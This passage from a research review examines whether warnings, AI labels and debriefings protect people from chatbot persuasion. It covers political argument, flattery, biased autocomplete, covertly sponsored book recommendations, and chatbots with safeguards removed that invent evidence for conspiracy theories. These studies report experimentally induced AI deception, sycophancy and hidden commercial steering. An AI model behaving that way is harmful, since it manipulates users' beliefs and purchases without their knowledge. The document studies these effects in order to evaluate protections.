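| "Expert AI model" label, compared with no label (Gallegos and colleagues) | −1% | −20% to 18% |
| General notice that AI may not be perfectly neutral (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| Lighter warning of bias against the user's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| Heavier warning of bias against the user's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% | 16% to 40% |
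| Warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% | 37% to 60% |

If the AI label reduced the message's effect by up to 18 per cent, the researchers could have missed it. They would probably have detected a reduction of 28 per cent, so the null result is evidence against one that large. People who read the same message under a human expert's name moved about 1 point further than people who saw the AI label, with an interval from 0.8 points less to 2.9 points more. But the comparison with no label is the relevant one for a labelling law, which would put AI labels on messages that would otherwise carry none.

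Orchinik and Rand's estimate of 48 per cent is probably too high. In the first of their two studies, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced their attitude change by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced it by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51). Orchinik and Rand then converted the result for each topic to a percentage and averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

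Each topic in the second study had only about 27 people per group, so chance could distort the average percentage reduction. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to be unusually easy to persuade, that topic would show a large percentage reduction and also look more precise, so it would count for more in the average. Pooling the results in points avoids this problem and gives a reduction of 2.06 points. Unwarned people moved 8.42 points on average, which would make the reduction about a quarter. That figure is rough too, because the 8.42 has an interval from 0.50 to 16.34 and the two averages weight the studies differently. The warning probably removed between a quarter and a half of the effect. If the true figure is near the lower end, this warning worked about as well as DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

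On the other hand, the percentages probably understate how much of the persuasion the warnings removed. None of these three experiments included people who received no persuasive message, so the percentages are shares of the total change in people's answers from before to after. People who start with a firm view tend to give a milder answer the second time even without persuasion. Both chatbot experiments mostly had the AI argue against firm views, so part of the change was probably not persuasion.

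Everyone in the flattery experiment talked to the flattering chatbot. Without a group that talked to an impartial one, we can't tell how much the flattery influenced people, or what share of that influence a warning removed. The available figures are differences, in standard deviations, between people who saw a warning banner and people who didn't.

| Outcome | Warning that the chatbot may flatter | The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being |
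|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 SD or more. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the −0.01 for willingness to repair the relationship meets that rule. The other three are compatible with either no protection or a modest amount.

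If flattery had raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.4 SD (an invented figure), a reduction of 0.08 SD would be a fifth of that effect, and the interval would run from slightly below zero to nearly half of it. Such a result would not contradict the political experiments.

The contrast between trust and judgement is also weaker than it sounds. The estimated fall in trust in the chatbot's competence (0.11 SD) is barely larger than the estimated fall in people's belief that they were right (0.08 or 0.09 SD), although only the fall in trust is statistically significant. The researchers measured that belief with a single question, which usually gives noisy answers, and noise makes a real change look smaller in standard deviations. The better evidence that the warnings failed is that the harsher one left people's willingness to apologise or make amends almost unchanged.

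The autocomplete experiment may also have missed a modest benefit. If its four groups (no AI, biased suggestions alone, biased suggestions with a warning beforehand, and biased suggestions with an explanation afterwards) were equal in size, each had about 275 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would then be about 0.17 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for attitudes that participants had reported weeks earlier. The experiment could therefore have detected a warning that eliminated an effect of, say, 0.4 SD, but not one that reduced it by a quarter. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, concluded that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, but it would be safer to conclude that neither the warning nor the explanation helped very much.

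Imprecision therefore explains only part of the conflict. The AI label and the general notice about neutrality both had less effect than the partisan warnings, and the intervals are narrow enough to take the difference seriously.

### Who wrote it and what it is for

A label such as "AI-generated" shows readers that a machine wrote a message, but not why anyone wanted them to read it. A warning can also disclose the message's purpose, such as persuading them to support one side. Persuasion knowledge, the familiarity with sales tactics that optimists rely on, is mostly knowledge of such purposes.

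DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the best test of whether a notice's content matters, because they randomly assigned people to different notices before otherwise similar conversations. The general notice said that AI companies try to reduce bias, though "no system can be perfectly neutral on all topics", and that people should treat the answers as helpful tools, not as the final truth. In the lighter partisan warning, Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material and might be biased against conservative positions, and Democrats read the reverse. Persuasion differed between these two notices by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (about 0.07 to 0.41), or a fifth of the whole persuasive effect.

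The heavier warning added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. All of this was true, but the researchers chose it to suit the reader's politics. Democrats learned of his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats. The extra material made little difference on average. But among people who started out strongly convinced of a misconception, the heavier warning as a whole reduced the share who completely reversed their view, from 34.4 per cent with no notice to 22.1 per cent.

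These warnings may have worked by provoking party loyalty, without teaching people anything about how chatbots behave. The political experiments by Orchinik and Rand suggest that a warning can work without provoking that loyalty. Their warning didn't mention a party or a sponsor. It explained that chatbots make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

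In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference (a reduction of 3.50 points with this detail and 3.23 without it), but with about 400 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable effect. The older forewarning experiments also found similar resistance whether people were warned of an intention to persuade or told only the topic and position.

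The flattery banner fits this pattern. It described a behaviour, agreeing with people who are wrong, but gave users no reason to think anyone was working against them. The shortest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on any measure, presumably because users already knew this.

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly 95 per cent of readers who saw the label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw no label. But the label may have reassured readers as much as it put them off, since it described the author as an "expert AI model" with training in American policy. The messages, generated with GPT-4o, were also accurate, because the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. Readers who ignored the label may have been reasoning well, since a sound argument for importing cheaper medicines is just as sound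 if a machine wrote it. The researchers collected the responses in July 2024, and people who have since become warier of AI might react more negatively to a plainer label.

Authorship matters much more for pictures, because a photograph of an arrest is evidence of the arrest only if somebody was there with a camera. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's main claim by 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.24), and a label describing the image as manipulated reduced it by 0.27 SD (0.16 to 0.37).

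The second experiment tested the two kinds of information separately and together. Disclosing that AI had generated the image reduced belief about as much (0.18 SD on average) as warning that the image could mislead people (0.14 SD). A label with both reduced it by 0.34 SD. However, in both experiments, the plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

Evidence is mixed on whether text becomes less persuasive when people think an AI wrote it. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss. Tomaino found that people who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful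 Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions. The effect of an AI label on text therefore seems to depend on the setting, and there is no good reason to expect it to protect people reliably.

Several laws rely on such labels. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires labels on certain kinds of AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act, which passed a month later, calls for conspicuous disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio, the media for which the evidence for labels is strongest. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill on minors' use of them as examples of proposals that depend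 on disclosure. If a companion chatbot's main danger is flattery, telling users that it is an AI will probably do very little to protect them.

Labels can still be useful because they let people who want to avoid AI-generated text do so, even if they don't make the text less persuasive to those who read it.

### Something to argue with or check

A warning may also work better when users can act on it. In an open debate, a warned user can raise an objection or ask the chatbot for its sources. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people did push back. The researchers had a language model read two conversations at a time and judge which person was more argumentative. They compared each of the 2,010 conversations with about 60 others and calculated a score for every participant.

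People who had seen the heavier warning wrote more and argued more than people who had seen no notice, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. So they don't seem to have taken the easiest way to resist, which was to simply stop listening to a source they distrusted. They argued back with the effort that DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected of people defending their political side. The result also fits the older theory that forewarning protects people by getting them to think of counter-arguments.

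The warning made people argue more and made them harder to persuade, but the transcripts don't show that arguing caused the resistance, because people who remain unconvinced for any other reason will also argue more. The lighter warning protected people almost as well as the heavier one, although the heavier one produced the clearest change in how people argued. Some of the protection may come from doubts that people don't express in the chat.

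Autocomplete gives people much less to argue with. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes a tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words as participants typed an essay, which they could accept by pressing tab. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. The suggestions favoured the tests, and people who used the tool were afterwards almost half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had found a similar shift among 1,506 people writing about social media.

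Reading the same arguments as a list shifted attitudes less than receiving them while writing. People may infer their opinions partly from what they see themselves write, or they may adjust their opinions afterwards to match the essay. In either case, the writer is by then responding to her own words, so a warning that the tool is biased comes too late or addresses the wrong source. But attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. A simpler explanation for these people is that the suggestions kept bringing one side's arguments to mind.

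Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, wondered whether warnings would work better alongside the suggestions than before or after the task. The flattery experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its banner stayed above the chat for the whole conversation and had no clear effect on how people judged their quarrel.

Resisting flattery also means arguing against oneself, as when a chatbot tells a woman who has fallen out with her sister that she behaved reasonably. People felt just as understood, validated and cared for with a warning banner as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a factual notice doesn't change. They also mention the third-person effect, since the woman may accept that chatbots often side with people who are wrong and still be sure that her sister was at fault.

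Like open argument, being able to check an AI's advice can make a warning useful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played doctors and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. A sample was positive or negative depending on whether it had more dark cells or more light ones, so participants could see the right answer. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and always made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified 25 more samples alone.

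People who received no warning tended to copy the AI's mistakes and kept making them when they later worked without it. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time reduced this more than the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning that AI can make errors also helped, although a similar notice had no effect on DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants. The likely reason is that people looking at a tissue sample can count the cells, while people talking about trade deficits usually have nothing comparable to look at.

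Even here the protection was incomplete. In the third experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

The AI label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues probably failed because of what it told people, not because they couldn't reply to the written message. Students in the old forewarning experiments couldn't reply to the speech they heard either, but they still resisted it by arguing in their heads. A direct test would give everyone the same warning about the same biased AI and let only half of them reply to the AI.

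Trust ratings are no substitute for such a test. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without detectably reducing trust in generative AI (it fell 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise). Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warning reduced trust without clearly reducing influence, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavier warning reduced both. The trust questions differed, since Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used. But a company that judged its warning by users' trust in the product could easily conclude that an effective warning had failed or that an ineffective one had worked.

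### How long a warning protects

All five teams measured the effect of their notices in the same sitting, so it is unclear whether people who saw a warning would still resist a chatbot days later. The older forewarning research has the same gap, because the experiments that Wood and Quinn pooled all gave the warning within fifteen minutes of the message.

The closest long-term evidence comes from psychological inoculation, which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them, often by showing them a weak example. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, had people play either Tetris or a game in which they spread fake news. The fake-news players became better at recognising unreliable headlines. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players at regular intervals, but it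 was no longer detectable after two months without testing.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed this with five experiments on more than 11,000 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Text and video lessons could remain effective for about a month, while the benefit of a game seemed to fade faster. The researchers attribute the fading largely to forgetting. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson prolonged the protection.

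A chatbot warning could well fade faster than this. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is under sixty words, and people read it once, without examples or practice. But its message that chatbots can have instructions to persuade is simple, and people may remember it long after they would have forgotten the details of a game. The inoculation studies also concern misinformation, which people can learn to spot, whereas a chatbot can persuade with selected true facts.

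A warning's long-term benefit depends on how quickly its effect fades. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning removes 40 per cent of a chatbot's influence on the day a user reads it, and that this effect halves every month. It would remove 20 per cent after one month and 10 per cent after two. Averaged over a year of steady use, a single warning at sign-up would remove about 5 per cent of the influence. If the company repeated the warning every month and each repetition fully restored its effect, the average would be about 29 per cent.

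Repeating a warning probably won't fully restore its effect, because people also get used to warnings, as the phone users in the study by Vance and colleagues did. If a company shows the same banner every day, users may remember the information but learn to ignore the banner. Inoculation boosters avoid some of this problem by making people recall or practise what they learned. That takes more of their time than a banner, and it is much easier to arrange in an experiment than in an app that people open forty times a week.

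## Whether telling people afterwards undoes the effect

Often nobody can warn users in time, because the steering is discovered only after they have acted on it. By then a user has formed a belief or bought something, and usually has reasons for it. Learning that the chatbot was biased may make her distrust it without changing her mind about the belief or the purchase.

### The sponsored books

The two e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues involved 2,012 Americans and a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

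The detection score in the table is the share of books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
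| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference, so nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, and their praise was rarely demonstrably false. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot also added caveats about the competing books or described them flatly.

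The label and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 12.6-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase. The persuasive chatbot had raised the rate of sponsored choices 34.4 points above the neutral chatbot's, so the label and warning removed about a sixth of its effect, though the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to removing more than a third. The labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment.

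The chatbot meant to avoid notice kept only about two-fifths of the persuasive effect, partly because it described the unsponsored books more fully. Only 14.6 per cent of its users reported any bias, which was not clearly more than the 11.7 per cent of search-page users who did.

### What the second choice measures

Participants chose between their book and a dollar both before and after learning which books were sponsored, and the second answer determined what they received.

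Of the 404 people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, 152 kept their book at first. After the debriefing, 26 of them switched to the dollar and 5 other people switched from the dollar to the book, so the share keeping a book fell by 5.2 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change. They conclude that people largely stood by the choices the chatbot had produced.

The 5-point drop understates how strongly people reacted, because more than three-fifths of the group had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Among the 152 who had kept a book, 17 per cent gave it up. Some of these 152 had presumably chosen unsponsored books, so the debriefing gave them little reason to reconsider. If 61 per cent of them had sponsored books, the same share as in the whole group, and only those people switched, then 28 per cent of the people with sponsored books gave them up.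 But 10 of the 133 people who had kept a book from the search page also gave it up, so the chatbot's persuasion can't explain all of the switching.

A more serious limitation is that nobody could go back to the catalogue and choose a different book. A shopper might wish she had picked the novel that the chatbot dismissed in one line, yet still prefer the book she has to a dollar. The experiment therefore can't show how far a debriefing would reverse the steering towards sponsored titles.

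The chatbot also had no clear effect on whether people kept their books. Before the debriefing, 37.6 per cent of its users kept their book, compared with 33.1 per cent of people who used the search page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards the figures were 32.4 and 31.8 per cent. The debriefing may have barely mattered, or it may have removed nearly all of a small extra tendency among chatbot users to keep the book.

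The size of the payment matters too. In a pilot, almost everybody took the cash when the researchers offered two dollars, so most people who turned down one dollar probably valued their book at between one and two. If so, the debriefing reduced the book's value to most of them by less than a dollar, but that could still be a large part of what it was worth.

People who had seen the labels and warning were just as likely to change their minds after the debriefing as people who hadn't, although they already had most of the information. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, was more informative than the labels. The share keeping their book also fell by 3.2 percentage points among users of the neutral chatbot, which had not argued for any book, so some people may have changed their minds just because they disliked discovering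 a hidden sponsor.

### Conspiracy theories, promoted and then rebutted

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a much larger reversal in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence.

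One participant saw a 49 per cent chance that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. The average changes were smaller.

| Model | Rise after the chatbot promoted the theory | Fall after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
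|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 5.8 points lower |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.2 points lower |

The columns don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the rise for people's starting beliefs.

In the correction, participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript of the first conversation and was instructed to rebut each false claim in it. They rated their belief again only after both steps, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the rebuttal.

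Everyone who heard the case for a theory received the correction, so there is also no uncorrected group for comparison. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they had just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them and knew what answer the researchers expected. But a fall of 15 to 19 points seems too large for this to be the whole explanation.

Costello and colleagues say that the correction more than undid the effect, and people did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But their belief fell less than it did after an honest conversation, in which the chatbot argued against the theory from the outset. In the first experiment, belief fell by 5.8 points among people who heard the false case and then the correction, and by 12.1 points among those who had the honest conversation. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. People may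 still have believed part of the false case, or rebutting particular claims may persuade people less than arguing against the whole theory.

In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. The correction again reversed the increases. This time the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people whose chatbot had argued against a theory, and their belief stayed down, so the correction didn't merely make people reject whatever the first chatbot had told them.

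A correction may reach the person a chatbot misled but not the people she has told. To see how far the false beliefs might spread, the researchers had participants in the fourth experiment write mock social media posts before the correction. The share who would probably post in favour of their theory rose by about 9 points after conversations with Claude or Grok, but neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. After conversations against a theory, the share fell by 24 points. People seem more cautious about posting a conspiracy theory than about believing it.

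### Why a rebuttal may do more than a disclosed motive

The shopper may still find the chatbot's reasons good after learning that a sponsor was behind the recommendation. If it said that the book would suit someone who likes slow mysteries, and she does like them, the sponsorship doesn't make this false. The debriefing also doesn't tell her what was good about the books the chatbot played down. By contrast, the participant who worried about chemicals from aircraft heard that the trails were ordinary condensation, which undermined the false evidence and gave another explanation for the trails.

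Keeping the book could also be reasonable. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so these were on average as good as the others.

The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. A scale from 0 to 100 registers changes of mind too small to alter a choice between a book and a dollar. Costello and colleagues also recruited people who were unsure, and used a full second conversation to correct them. Telling the autocomplete tool's users about its bias after they had written their essays likewise had no detectable effect on their attitudes. A fair test would use the same chatbot and outcome throughout, and randomly give people the motive, the rebuttal, both or neither.

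Rebuttals also have a limit, since a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Only 5.9 per cent of its supporting claims were clearly false, so a correction that listed falsehoods would address few of its claims. A useful correction would have to supply the context that the chatbot left out, as would one for the book shoppers.

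The headset experiment by Wei and colleagues offers a little evidence on whether revealing a method, without rebutting anything, weakens its effect. Participants were told that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Across all the conversations with a defined direction, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 when it had these signals and in 12 of 46 when it did not. Persuasiveness ratings fell after the disclosure, but the researchers found no clear sign that the advantage from having the signals changed. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a change.

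One participant knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." That may explain why the disclosure had little effect on opinions, since knowing about the sensor didn't reveal which arguments to distrust. However, the experiment did not test whether disclosure reverses an earlier change of mind, because participants discussed new topics after the announcement and didn't rate the earlier ones again.

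Debriefing changes ratings of a chatbot's advice more readily. In an experiment with a tool for exposing manipulative tactics, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that a debriefing lowered the rated accuracy of a manipulative chatbot's advice by 0.98 points, from about 4.9 to 3.9, among people without the tool. People with the tool already gave lower ratings, and theirs fell by another 0.61. As with the labelled books, the debriefing changed people's judgements even when they had received help beforehand. But people can lower their rating of the advice and still keep the opinion they formed from it.

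### Information that outlasts its correction

People may keep using false information in their reasoning even after a clear retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. People read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable materials caused it, and a later one withdraws this. When researchers then ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the flammable materials, including some who remember the correction.

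According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information, but often not to the level of people who never read it. This finding is well established, and the works cited for it include a meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues.

One explanation is that when a correction withdraws the cause of an event, such as a fire, people no longer know why it happened. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people need a coherent alternative explanation. On this account, telling people that an electrical fault started the fire should work better than telling them only that the flammable materials didn't. The correction that Costello and colleagues used could supply such alternatives, which may be why people's average belief ended below its starting level.

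But the conspiracy experiments asked people directly about their beliefs, while research on continued influence usually asks people to draw inferences. Someone might rate the aircraft theory 10 and still feel uneasy when she sees trails in the sky. The experiments could have missed this kind of influence.

AI-generated videos can affect people who know they are fake. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fabricated confession. In the second experiment, an invented local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

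People who saw the fake video without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. A specific warning that this video was fake reduced the average to 0.62. A control group, who watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, gave an average of −0.29. Compared with the control group, the warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. Most people, including most of those who said they believed the warning, still relied on the fake video to some extent.

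The researchers gave the warning before the video, so this isn't a test of later disclosure. They also acknowledge that the setting may have confused people. The official was fictional, and participants may have assumed he was meant to be guilty in the story even if the video was fake. Adding an attack on the speaker's reputation may not make a warning more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this with a fabricated witness who accused someone of a crime, and found no added effect.

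### When people forget why they distrusted the source

Disclosure could also work at first and then wear off. In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget their reason for distrusting it sooner than they forget its content. A user might remember a chatbot's claim that a supplement improves sleep after forgetting that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

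In the bus-lane example, part of the persuasive effect remained after disclosure, but it fell from 5 points to 3 over a month. With a sleeper effect, it would have risen, say from 5 points to 6. The next table uses invented figures to show how this could happen. The chatbot's arguments add 10 points at first and lose half their effect every four weeks. Distrust removes 8 points at first, but that reduction halves every week.

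| Weeks after the disclosure | Effect of the arguments alone | Reduction from distrust | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

The disclosure seems to remove four-fifths of the effect on the first day, but the effect then more than doubles within two weeks before fading. Researchers who measured it only on the first day and after eight weeks would find effects of 2 and 2.5 points and miss the rise in between.

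Psychologists argued for decades about whether the sleeper effect was real. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes it as notoriously hard to reproduce and reports 16 experiments on it. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, the effect appeared reliably when people paid attention to the arguments, learned the reason for distrust only after the message, and rated the source's trustworthiness straight away. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín supported these findings and, as *Sleeper Effects* notes, also found that the effect occurs reliably when people think deeply about the message.

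A debriefing after a conversation with a chatbot meets several of these conditions. The user has usually paid attention, she learns about the deception afterwards, and researchers often ask her immediately how much she trusts the system. *The continued influence effect and situation models* explains why the order could matter. People who learn early that a source is unreliable can take this into account as they form their picture of events, but those who learn it later may store it separately from that picture, and the connection between the two can fade. The researchers expected 45 minutes to be long enough for the connection to fade.

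A rebuttal should be less vulnerable to forgetting than a disclosed motive, because it changes what people think about the subject as well as the source. But people can forget rebuttals too. Labels on false news stories may also lose their effect over time. According to the title of *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, such warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time". Similarly, in the department-store experiment on flattery, more people chose the flattering store's coupon after three days than immediately.

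None of these experiments tested whether an AI's influence returns after a disclosure or correction. Salvi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Clark and Lewandowsky all measured their outcomes within a single session. Costello and colleagues report no follow-up of the corrected beliefs. The month-long follow-up of political conversations with GPT-4o came after a debriefing, but it had no comparison group that wasn't debriefed.

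There is some evidence that a good rebuttal by an AI can last for months when the false belief came from elsewhere. In the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, the reduction in belief after conversations with an AI was as large after two months as at first. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes similar conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. These reduced conspiracy beliefs about the events compared with control groups. One to two months later, participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories according to some analyses, but not all. However, the people in these studies had not also heard a persuasive chatbot argue for the false belief.

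## Whether users become better judges or only more suspicious

People who believe less of what a chatbot tells them are harder to mislead, but they may also be harder to inform. Most experiments on warnings measure how much a one-sided or deceptive system sways people. By that measure, a user who ignores all of the system's claims looks as well protected as one who has learned to spot the false ones. Researchers can tell these users apart only if they also test how people respond to true claims.

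Discernment means accepting true claims while rejecting false ones. A simple measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims. Suppose a user accepts 90 per cent of a chatbot's true claims and 50 per cent of its false ones, and after a warning the rates fall to 70 and 30 per cent. The gap is 40 points both times, so she has become more suspicious but no more discerning.

Whether this suspicion helps her depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

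| Share of the chatbot's claims that are false | Claims she judges correctly before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 70% |

Some researchers use a different measure, d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts one from the other. The user's d′ falls from 1.28 to 1.05, so by this measure the warning has made her a slightly worse judge. Her d′ falls because the drop from 90 to 70 per cent spans more standard deviations than the drop from 50 to 30.

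### Lessons about how AI works

Three studies of lessons or instructions recorded how people responded to both good and bad advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Before the puzzles, some students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, while the others read only a brief introduction.

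Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images with advice from a pretend AI, and told some of them to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils, mostly 13 to 15 years old. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the time the prompt left out information the chatbot needed.

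Each cell in the table gives the figure for people without the lesson or instruction, then the figure for people with it.

| Experiment | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru (puzzle answers) | 80.9% → 63.2% | 55.9% → 48.7% | 25.0 → 14.5 |
| Peters and Scharlau (image advice) | 85.9% → 85.1% | 46.0% → 44.2% | 39.8 → 40.9 |
| Clerc and colleagues (prompts) | 79.2% → 74.4% | 66.7% → 51.5% | 12.5 → 22.9 |

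The Estonian students seem to have become more suspicious without becoming better judges. The lesson clearly made them reject more correct answers, but the small drop in their acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The gap between how often they accepted correct answers and how often they accepted wrong ones narrowed, but with only 36 students, that could also be due to chance.

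Students also gained little from rejecting wrong answers. Across both groups, they did so 69 times but then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times, which is hardly better than guessing. Suspicion helps people much less when they have no better answer to replace the advice.

The instruction to stay sceptical barely changed what advice people accepted. Peters and Scharlau found that sceptical participants gained slightly less from correct advice and had no clear protection against incorrect advice, after allowing for how well each person had classified the images alone. For part of the session, the researchers reduced the accuracy of the advice from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. People's trust fell and had not recovered by the end, but their reported use of the advice returned to its earlier level.

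The workshop is the most encouraging of the three. Pupils who attended rejected more of the incomplete prompts than other pupils did, and accepted the complete ones about as often. When trained pupils accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for untrained pupils. Trained pupils also seem to have learned how to replace a prompt. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they rejected a complete prompt than when they used it, while trained pupils' scores did not drop.

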